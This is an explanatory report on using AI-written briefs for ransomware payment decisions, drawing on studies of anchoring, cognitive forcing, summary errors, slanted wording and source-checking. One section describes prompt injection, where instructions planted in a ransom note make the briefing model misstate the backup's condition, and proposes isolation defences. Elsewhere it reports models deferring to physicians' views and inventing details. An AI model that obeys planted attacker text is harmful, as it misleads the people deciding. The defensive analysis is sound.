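People who saw only the AI's estimate averaged 0.173 (lower is better), and those who saw only its evidence for and against averaged 0.185. Those who worked alone averaged 0.200, and those who saw both the estimate and the evidence averaged 0.201. The evaluative AI group, who had to press buttons to see the evidence, did worst at 0.230. The differences weren't statistically significant.

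The buttons may have been part of the problem, because only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. Kornowicz also describes an experiment on house prices by Le and colleagues that displayed some evidence from the start. In that experiment, evidence without a recommendation improved decisions and didn't slow them down. An organisation that tries this approach should probably print the evidence for both sides on the page instead of waiting for a busy executive to ask for it.

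Kornowicz's results also cast doubt on the premise about reasons. Participants who had worked alone mentioned an average of 3.1 of the personal facts when describing how they had decided. Every group with AI help mentioned about two or fewer, and the evaluative group mentioned the fewest, at 1.6. This is a crude measure of reasoning, but it gives no sign that withholding the recommendation led people to use their own reasons again.

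### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement so that a person has to think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the practice to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring people to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI advice, it can mean requiring people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or making them wait for the advice.

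According to Miller's summary of the best-known experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance, particularly on wrong recommendations, but made no significant difference to overall performance. Participants also liked it least of the designs they tried.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

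The procedure is worth trying for a ransom decision. An executive can write down a provisional answer in five minutes, and dislike of the procedure matters less when people rarely have to use it. The executive should probably keep the answer private at this stage, because someone who has announced "we will never pay" may defend that position against good advice.

### Evidence that the reader can open

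Withholding the verdict is useful only if readers look at what remains. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict, its certainty and, in two of the three groups, a written explanation. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

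Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source. They accepted the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly change how often they relied on the verdict.

Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that received explanations. People apparently read a fluent summary in place of some of the sources, so a brief, which is mostly fluent summary, would probably have the same effect.

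The experiment doesn't show how much the documents reduced reliance on wrong verdicts, because every group had them. Participants also lost very little by choosing "do more research". A chief executive whose deadline is an hour away may not have that option, and might accept more than a third of the wrong claims.

Some participants found evidence more credible if it contained statistics, even though Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources. A precise restore time could likewise seem more credible to a board, even if it comes from a guess.

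### Physicians who improved on weak advice

The strongest evidence against withholding recommendations comes from the sepsis experiment. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In complex cases, specialists disagree about how much of each to give.

The AI looked up similar past patients and ranked treatments by how many of those patients had died. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices seemed better overall than those of the patients' own doctors, but it did significantly worse in some kinds of complex case. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complex cases to see what physicians would do with imperfect advice.

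The 228 participants were US critical care physicians. Each handled four to six cases and chose among 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every treatment, and the highest-rated treatments for each case counted as optimal. Each physician saw advice in one format, except in one randomly chosen case that came without advice.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
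|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |

No format differed significantly from unaided work. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference. Its odds of an optimal choice were 1.69 times those of unaided work (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58), but the p-value was 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. The recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. The experiment is evidence against the expectation that the most prescriptive format would harm decisions most, though it doesn't establish that a recommendation helps.

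Physicians who saw the single recommendation also did far better than if they had followed it exactly, partly because they adapted it. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one. For example, a physician advised to give neither fluids nor a vasopressor might give only a vasopressor.

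When the advice was good, physicians who saw it chose these neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%), although that increase wasn't significant by itself. With poor advice, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so the explanation it supports is plausible but still needs its own test.

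Seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". A recommendation can evidently prompt people to reason for themselves, at least when they know the subject.

Advice is harder to adapt when the answer is yes or no. An executive who thinks a recommendation to pay is half right still has to accept it or reverse it. Earlier on, the company can still ask for a test decryption, offer less, or buy the decryptor but not the promise to delete data, so the executive has more room to improve on advice given then than on advice about whether to release the money.

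The physicians also had more expertise in the decision they faced than most chief executives would have in a ransomware attack. Of the 228 physicians, 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, and 210 had at least five years' experience in intensive care.

None of the three formats was a neutral brief. The options to consider had the lowest predicted death rates and the options to avoid had the highest, so both lists ranked the treatments. The shortlist also anchored physicians, raising the share who chose a listed treatment from 15.6% to 38.5%, with no significant difference between good and poor advice. The closest thing to a neutral brief was the case description that everyone received, which was written by people, not a model. Unaided physicians had only that description.

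The experiment is also limited because it used specialists' ratings as a stand-in for patients' survival, and most participants worked at academic hospitals. It also leaves open what else a model could usefully provide. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, studied 25 physicians as they thought aloud with eight kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information had different effects, such as helping to resolve a contradiction or bringing an alternative to mind. A good brief could do both without making a recommendation.

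### Whether the person or the model should go first

If the model gives an opinion, the executive could read it before or after forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, while the other answered first, then saw the AI's view and could revise. Both groups could also read an AI-written synthesis of where the physician and the AI agreed and differed.

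Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's view before answering and 82% when they saw it afterward. The second group's answers before they saw the AI scored 75%, which served as the baseline. The 3-point gap between the two orders had a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most in practice.

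The AI was good at these cases, scoring 87% by itself, and anchoring on a good adviser helps, so this result is a weaker argument for showing the recommendation immediately than it looks. Unlike Qazi and colleagues, the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the adviser is wrong. Even here, seeing the AI's view second lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases, while raising it in 52.

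The AI's answers shifted towards the physicians' as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first. When the AI had already received the physician's answer, the figure was 48%, even though it was instructed to disregard that answer. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the model write it before anyone gives it the executive's view, and then decide when to show it.

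### An adviser that sometimes withholds advice

A briefing-only model might estimate the restore time and summarise the policy but decline to advise on the payment. Executives could find that reassuring or irritating. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied selective advice in an experiment where 455 people made eight personal finance decisions.

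One group received AI advice on every decision. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, selective advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. That difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers had been.

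The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. Before the AI first withheld advice, experts in both groups accepted it about equally often. Afterwards, acceptance fell among experts who kept getting advice every time, but not among those who got it selectively. Experts who got selective advice also reported less mental effort.

That finding applies better to a security analyst who handles alerts all day than to a chief executive who faces one ransom demand. The advice in the experiment was also always sound, so the results don't show whether selective advice makes people better at rejecting errors. But the instructions are worth copying, because an executive who hasn't been told why the model doesn't recommend whether to pay might assume the evidence is evenly balanced.

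### What analysts asked for in 2023 and 2024

Security staff have sometimes seemed to prefer help without verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned computer commands, often asking what a command did, 22% asked for help with writing or editing text, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

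CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, concluded that analysts preferred to get evidence and context and make their own decisions. That may be true, but the analysts also had good reasons not to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to the company's internal systems, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the information needed to tell whether an alert was serious. The analysts were volunteers at one company, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries.

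The study is best read as a record of how people used earlier models. In 2026, Banstola and colleagues observed university analysts whose AI companion could search the relevant systems, and the analysts kept most of its verdicts. People's willingness to accept a model's verdict probably depends on what the model can access, and current models can access much more than those in the study. An organisation therefore can't rely on its staff's habits to keep the model in a briefing role.

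### Choosing a design

The simplest design is to give the board a brief with no recommendation. No recommendation pulls the reader towards one option, and nobody has to wonder later whether the model made the decision. This suits an organisation that has never tested its model on realistic cases and so doesn't know how good its recommendations would be. The drawback is that the board gives up a second opinion that might be better than its own. A director who wants one can still ask a chatbot on a phone, but the chatbot won't have the company's files, and the company may have no record of the exchange.

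A sealed recommendation keeps the second opinion but delays it:

1. The model writes the brief and, in a separate file, a recommendation with reasons.
2. The decision-maker reads only the brief, then writes down a provisional decision and what would change it.
3. Someone else opens the file and shows it to the decision-maker.
4. The decision-maker keeps or changes the decision and records why.

This order keeps the person's and the model's initial views independent, and it provides the first judgement needed to measure how far the advice moved the person. It could also expose a serious oversight before the ransom is paid. But if the model disagrees an hour before the deadline, the executive has a yes-or-no choice and little time to find out who is right. Rejecting a recommendation might also look bad in a later lawsuit, which gives directors a reason to follow it regardless of its quality.

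In the remaining design, the model critiques the decision-maker's draft. The executive writes "refuse, because the backup works and we must notify customers anyway", and the model lists the evidence against each reason and anything the executive has missed. This design is the closest to Miller's Prudence. It also lets the executive respond to an objection by adapting the decision instead of reversing it, for example by ordering a test restore.

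A model asked to critique the executive's draft may simply agree with it, as GPT-4 tended to do in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Or, if the draft is to refuse payment, the model's objections may read as a recommendation to pay. Asking for an equally demanding critique of the option the executive rejected should reduce both risks, though none of these experiments tested that on a ransom decision.

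For a single payment, a brief followed by this two-sided critique seems best, because it examines the executive's reasons without recommending an option. The sealed recommendation is more useful in rehearsals, where a company can check the advice many times and learn whether it is good.

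## Writing the brief and checking it for errors and slant

A chief executive facing a deadline will probably read two pages and may not read ten, so the brief has room for about 900 words. A fixed template stops the model from using them all on whatever the incident reports describe best. It also makes omissions easier to see, because few readers would notice that a brief doesn't mention a second intrusion, but most would notice a blank next to the question "Is there any evidence that the attackers still have access?"

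### A two-page template

The sample entries below are for the food distributor that has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to pay $2 million.

| Field | What goes in it | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and true deadline | The act that needs approval, and the last moment when each choice is still useful | Whether to pay $2 million in bitcoin. Attackers' deadline: Sunday, 6 p.m. True deadline for paying: Sunday, 6 a.m. |
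| Established facts | What somebody has observed, with the source and time | The order system is encrypted (incident lead, Saturday, 5:10 a.m.) |
| Inferences | Judgements, each with a probability and the name of the person who made it | The off-site backup is likely to restore the order system (70%, backup engineer) |
| Unknowns | Open questions, and how soon someone could settle each | Whether the backup restores: three hours from the start of a test, which nobody has started |
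| Legal bars | Which checks a lawyer has made, and what remains open | No sanctions match for the group's name or bitcoin address (law firm, Saturday, 11 a.m.). Opinion on the remaining risk: blank |
| Options | Every option, including waiting and refusing | Pay for everything, pay for the decryptor only, offer less, ask for more time, refuse |
| Case for and against each option | The strongest argument on each side | For asking for time: the restore test could finish first. Against: the attackers may publish some files |
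| What would change the picture | Findings that should make the reader think again | A failed restore test, a sanctions match, a free key from the police |

A negotiator may be able to move the attackers' deadline. The true deadline, which can come earlier, is the time after which waiting removes an option or makes it less useful. Suppose the distributor runs out of stock at noon on Monday, a decryptor needs 24 hours to unlock the order system, and buying the bitcoin takes six hours. To avoid running out, the company would have to decide by 6 a.m. on Sunday, 12 hours before the attackers' deadline. Questions that someone can answer by then are worth pursuing first.

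The organisation should write the standard list of options before an attack. The model can add options but not remove them, so a free decryption key from the police stays on the list even if no incident report mentions one. For every option, the brief should cover what it costs, how long it takes, what could go wrong and how good the evidence is.

In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) used 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to build a checklist for useful security reports. It includes a clear account of the business impact, explicit assumptions, and detail that suits the reader's role, all of which belong in a ransom brief. It also includes a persuasive conclusion and a prioritised list of next actions. Those are reasonable in a report on what technicians should fix, but in a brief about whether to pay they would amount to a recommendation. An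 organisation that adapts its existing report template will need to remove them.

### Facts, judgements and probability words

US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for intelligence analysts, tells them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. In a ransom brief, "the backup log records a completed job at 11:10 p.m. on Friday" is a fact, while "the backup will work" is a judgement, even if everyone agrees with it.

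The directive also fixes what probability words mean:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These words are useful in conversation, but the ranges they cover can be too wide for a decision about money. Suppose a decryptor would save four days at $150,000 a day. If it is "likely" to work, meaning a 55% to 80% chance, its expected value is between $330,000 and $480,000. If the attackers want $400,000, the company breaks even at a 67% chance, near the middle of that range, so the board can't tell from "likely" whether the price is worth paying. The brief should print the engineer's own figure or range next to the word.

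The directive bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An engineer might give the backup a 70% chance of working after reading a log, or after restoring half the servers. The estimate is the same, but the restoration justifies more confidence in it. A brief can state its confidence in a separate sentence: "Confidence is low, because the estimate rests on a log, not a test."

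An estimate can be wrong even if its wording has a fixed meaning. A model can easily write "70%" or "40%", but either figure means little if it comes from a general impression of how backups tend to perform. A named person who knows the company's systems should make any estimates about them, and the model should only copy those estimates into the brief.

### Limits on what the model can reach

A model that writes briefs needs to read the logs, the insurance policy, the ransom note and the experts' reports. It doesn't need to change or send anything, so the organisation can set firm technical limits:

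- The model reads copies and cannot alter the originals.
- It has no access to bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets or the accounts of anyone who can approve a payment.
- It cannot send messages, including to the attackers, or open web pages, because a web request can carry data out of the company.
- It runs outside the affected network, where the intruders can't watch it or switch it off.

Without web access, the model can't look up the latest sanctions list, so someone has to supply it as a file. That seems acceptable, since a lawyer should be checking the list anyway.

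They also leave the attackers one way to influence the decision, through the brief itself. Instructions planted in a ransom note could make even a read-only model describe the backup as corrupted and frighten a board into paying. The organisation should treat everything the attackers write as evidence, never as instructions. Telling the model to do this helps but isn't dependable, because the model processes that instruction and the attackers' text in much the same way.

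It is safer to give the attackers' messages to a separate model that has access to nothing else. That model extracts a few predetermined items, such as the price, deadline, bitcoin address and promises, and a person checks them against the original messages. The model that writes the brief receives only that list. The brief should introduce each item with "The attackers claim".

The model also needs the option to leave a field blank, and it should give the reason when it does. "Investigators searched the outgoing traffic from 1 to 14 June and found no sign of data theft" means something different from "Nobody has looked yet", but both could become "no evidence of data theft" in a hurried summary.

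### Google's test of machine-written summaries

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google in which a model summarised real incidents. The researchers recruited 18 of the company's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. They also chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each involving cloud intrusions, unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a light model from 2024, received the details of each incident without the final summary and wrote its own two- or three-sentence summary.

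Fifteen analysts read the incident files and compared the model's summaries with those that colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the model's in the other 83. They said the model's summary omitted important details in 73 comparisons (35%) and contained factual errors in 89 (42%). They found factual errors in the human summary in nine (4%).

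The human summaries also had omissions: in 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the model's summary for including relevant details, many of which were missing from the human one. The model did worst on malware, the category closest to ransomware. For malware, analysts preferred the human summary 79% of the time and complained of omissions in the model's summary 62% of the time.

Some of the errors would matter a great deal in a ransom brief. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. A third described a project owner as working to improve security, a claim that appeared nowhere in the incident file.

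The prompt included instructions to stick to facts and make no assumptions, but also to cover what people were doing to resolve the incident and, if it was still going on, the next steps. If the model finds nothing about next steps, it must either leave them out or make something up, and the prompt didn't mention that it could leave them out. Kramer and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the inventions, but it is a good reason to allow blanks explicitly. The limit of two or three sentences may explain some of the omissions.

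Several analysts judged each summary, so the 42% is a share of comparisons, not of summaries. The analysts only had to explain their preference, so they may not have listed every mistake. In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts and reported correcting factual errors in 44 of them (59%), though sometimes only "a little".

Editing produced much better results. Two analysts who hadn't taken part earlier compared the edited joint drafts with the original human summaries. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the joint draft 116 times (77%) and the human summary 17 times (11%), and judged the rest about equal.

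This comparison probably favors the joint summaries. The original authors wrote theirs during their daily work, whereas the editors knew they were in a study of summaries, so some of the improvement may come from extra care and not from the model. A fairer comparison would have used summaries that the editors wrote from scratch. Kramer and colleagues asked the editors to write some of these but didn't show them to the two judges.

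Analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who disliked working with the model mostly objected to the effort of checking its facts.

One analyst gave a different reason for writing summaries by hand, saying it "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case". An incident lead who only corrects a model's draft may lose that benefit. Writing five lines from memory before opening the draft would preserve some of it and let the lead see at once if the model had missed something obvious.

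### How far newer models change the picture

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a poor guide to what current models can do. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about what had happened in 25 incidents, and on 135 alerts that might be false alarms. The models could run forensic tools. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, significantly outperformed earlier models, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Newer models have since replaced both.

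The benchmark assumes that the evidence is intact and available. Ransomware victims often can't assume that, because the attackers may have encrypted or deleted the logs. A better model makes fewer mistakes with the evidence it has, but it can't replace logs that no longer exist.

Jajodia and colleagues also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" assumes that somebody scanned the network, so they first asked whether there was any evidence of a scan. The same change would work in the instructions for a ransom brief. "Is there any evidence that the attackers took data, and if so, what?" would work better than "What data did the attackers steal?", which invites a list, because it allows the model to report that there is no evidence.

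Even a very accurate model needs checking, because a brief contains many claims. If a brief makes 30 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 0.1% per claim, it falls to about 3%. A company can estimate its model's error rate by repeating Google's comparison on its own closed incidents. Google's first experiment took the median analyst 56 minutes, so repeating it with 15 analysts would take about 14 analyst-hours.

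### How accurate statements can favour one option

A brief presented as neutral is slanted if its choice of material, order or wording favours one option. Checking every fact won't remove the slant, because each fact may be true.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, a study of 1,912 people in the US. Participants read summaries of a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, either from Wikipedia or in factually accurate versions by GPT-4o. On related issues, those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries gave opinions 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those who read Wikipedia's. The difference was 0.21 points when the researchers instructed the model to take a liberal view.

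These shifts in opinion are small, and the participants had no decision to make. The result is still a concern for anyone who writes briefs, because the ordinary summaries were slanted even though their facts were correct and nobody had asked for a slant.

A summary can influence readers more when it changes the tone of its source. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Some 84% of those who read the summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, though the university calls it "32% more likely". The researchers picked summaries that drastically changed the tone of the review, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary would have less effect.

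Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, report that LLM-generated summaries changed the tone of the source in 26.42% of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in 10.12%. The models they tested were mostly small or old.

#### Order

The model may neglect material that comes late in its sources, and the reader may give more weight to whatever comes first in the brief.

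An earlier version of the San Diego paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains how the team measured the model's part. They split each source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each third:

*Primacy score* = share of summaries where s₁ > s₂ + 0.05

Here s₁ is the summary's similarity to the first third of the source, and s₂ is its similarity to the middle third. One of the more successful remedies was to summarise each third separately, at about equal length, and join the summaries. That could help with an incident file, where the newest report is often at the end and may contradict the first one. But none of the 18 remedies the team tried worked for every model and situation.

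In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction they favoured. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The order of material in a brief is therefore worth controlling, but it is probably not the most serious kind of slant.

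#### Unequal detail

A brief can give one option a paragraph of specific benefits and the other a single vague sentence. It can also express doubt about only one of them, for example by mentioning that the backup might fail but not that the decryptor might.

It is better for a brief to answer the same questions about each option than to give each option equal length, because the evidence may be lopsided. Some answers may be much shorter than others. If a sanctions match rules out payment, for example, a brief that spends half a page on the advantages of paying is misleading.

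#### Loss and gain wording

People treat the same outcome differently depending on whether it is described as a loss or a gain. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

Paying a ransom is a certain loss, while refusing is often a gamble on whether the backup works, so a brief's wording could plausibly affect the decision. "Paying saves four days" and "refusing loses four days" describe the same difference. A brief can avoid choosing between these wordings by giving the total time for each option, such as six days with a working decryptor and ten days without one.

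In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries about harms significantly changed what people intended to do, and summaries about benefits didn't. But the two effects didn't differ significantly, so this isn't good evidence that warnings are more persuasive. The summaries also contained different facts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording.

#### False causal confidence

Suppose a survey finds that companies that paid a ransom reopened sooner. Paying may have sped up their recovery, or they may have had better insurance and less damage. Writing "paying speeds up recovery" in the brief would assume the first explanation without evidence.

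Models can distinguish correlation from causation but often omit the distinction when asked for advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, on six cases in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. When the prompt called for academic scrutiny, the models declined to infer a cause in 91.7% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical advice on the same data, they declined in only 6.7% to 18.3%. Only one of the 200 answers to prompts asking for a concrete recommendation or a rationale declined to infer a cause.

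A request to brief a chief executive during an attack looks much more like a request for advice than like academic scrutiny. Okumura restored the model's caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases with a one-sentence follow-up asking it to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships".

In all six cases, the correct response was to withhold a causal claim, so the experiment didn't test whether the same sentence would also make a model withhold causal claims that the evidence supports. A person should therefore read the model's changes.

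### A slanted passage and its correction

The following invented passage about the distributor contains all four kinds of slant:

> Paying would bring the company back in about six days and protect 40,000 customers from having their records published. Earlier victims received working keys, and companies that pay reopen sooner. Refusing would cost $150,000 a day for at least ten days, with no guarantee that the backup works.

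This brief is slanted toward paying, even though it never names a preferred option and most of its claims could be sourced. It lists paying first and describes it as a gain, while describing refusal as a loss. It mentions the risk that the backup fails, but not the risk that the decryptor does. It also treats the attackers' promise as protection, presents a pattern among other companies as cause and effect, and omits the $2 million ransom from the cost of paying.

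A corrected version might read:

> If the company refuses to pay, engineers expect a restore to take ten days and cost $1.5 million in lost business. Nobody has tested the backup. If it fails, engineers expect recovery to take 40 days and cost $6 million. If the company pays the $2 million ransom and the decryptor works, they expect recovery to take six days and cost another $900,000. Nobody has tested the decryptor. If it fails, the company bears the cost of refusing as well as the ransom. The attackers promise to delete the customer records if the company pays, but nobody could check this, and the company must notify customers in either case. Two other victims say they received working keys. In one survey, companies that paid reopened sooner, but they may have differed in other ways.

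The correction is longer, and it changes what the decision seems to be about. In the slanted version, the choice is between getting the company back and losing money. In the corrected one, the financial side depends mainly on the backup. If the decryptor has an 80% chance of working, and technicians keep restoring systems in the meantime, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

*Refusing* = 1.5 + 4.5f

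*Paying* = 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (1.5 + 4.5f) = 3.02 + 0.9f

Here f is the chance that the backup fails. Paying is cheaper only if f is above about 42%. A three-hour restore test would show the board much more clearly whether it is, but the slanted passage would have given nobody a reason to order the test. The calculation can't settle the decision, because it leaves out the customers, the law and the harm of funding criminals.

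### Checks on the finished brief

The first step in checking the brief is to open the source for each claim and confirm that it supports the claim. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six chatbots told to cite their sources did so in about 85% to 98% of their answers, but it also points to growing evidence that citations in AI-written text often fail to support the claims beside them.

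If the model has to copy the exact line that supports each fact, ordinary software can search the file to confirm that the line exists. This catches invented quotations, but it can't detect when the model has misunderstood a real one, so a person still has to read the lines behind any claim that could change the decision. In the distributor's case, checking the state of the backup is much more important than checking the number of encrypted laptops.

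To test for order effects, the organisation can run the model again with the source documents and options in reverse order. The facts in the brief should stay the same. If the case for paying is weaker when it comes second, the model is responding to the order. The organisation can also reverse the options in half the board's printed copies. This won't remove an order effect on any one reader, but it should stop the effect from pushing the whole board the same way.

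A second brief can reveal omissions that checking the first would not. Another model or an analyst should write it from the same documents without seeing the first. If each writer independently misses an important fact 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if they miss the same facts for the same reasons, as two models reading the same out-of-date log might, the figure stays at 20%. An analyst who can phone the backup engineer is a better choice than a second model, if one is available.

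Readers who don't know who wrote the brief or what the company is inclined to do can test it for slanted wording by saying which option they think the author favours. If the choice is between paying and refusing and the brief gives no hint, their answers should split roughly evenly. A panel of three or four can't show much. With ten readers, a split of 8–2 or wider would happen by chance about 11% of the time, and 9–1 or wider about 2% of the time.

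Readers may also think the author favours refusing to pay simply because the facts favour refusing. To check whether the facts or the wording gave that impression, another group can read a bare list of the same facts and say which option the facts support. If that group is divided and the readers of the brief are not, the wording is probably responsible.

Nobody will assemble 20 readers on the night of an attack, so the blind test and most of the order tests should be done in advance, when the organisation can run them on invented cases and improve the template and the prompt. During an attack, there should still be time to trace the decisive claims, send the causal follow-up and have someone write a second brief.

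### How seldom readers open the sources

An executive may not follow the links in a brief, since most people don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users of ChatGPT, which did best, clicked on only about 12% of references.

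People don't check sources much more when they have a question to get right than when they search the web, where little is at stake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI. The AI supplied links for four of the questions, and 189 people never opened any. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

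Links also affected people who didn't open them. Several participants wrote that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. It also reduced the share who agreed with the wrong answer from 78.2% to 68.2%, so the links helped overall. But all of them led to real and mostly accurate pages, and models sometimes produce citations that don't.

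People check evidence much more when it is in front of them. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

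Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less. An executive who relies on the model may therefore be the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

Marking doubtful claims may help direct what little checking people do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. With one of them, people clicked on links for 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones. Without any marking, the two rates did not differ significantly. Even with marking, people did not open links for about four in five wrong answers.

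For the few claims that could change the decision, the brief should include the evidence itself, such as the relevant line of the backup log or a screenshot of the restore test. For the rest, it should list who opened each source and when. If nobody has opened a source, the brief should note that next to the claim.

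## Taking the decision: a worked ransom case

Even a good brief is of little use if nobody knows who should act on it, or if the payment it describes would be a crime. In this fictional case, a private British company makes valves at a single plant with 400 staff. At 5:20 on a Tuesday morning, the incident lead phones the chief executive. Attackers have encrypted the production-planning system, and the plant has stopped. They want £1.5 million in bitcoin by 6 p.m. on Thursday, in return for a decryptor and a promise to delete the staff and customer files they took.

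The NCSC's guidance for organisations considering payment covers much of what the chief executive now has to do. It asks victims to slow down, look for alternatives, involve experts and technical staff, assess the impact, check the law, find out how the attackers got in and record their decisions. It is general advice that leaves the final choice to the victim, and it neither sets a timetable nor deals with AI. A company that uses a model to write the brief could take the steps in this order:

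1. Confirm that a payment would be lawful.
2. Name the decision-maker and a deputy.
3. Write down a first view and the criteria for the decision.
4. Read the brief.
5. Hear somebody argue the other side.
6. Settle the most valuable unknown.
7. Decide.
8. Have a second person release any money.
9. Record the reasons.

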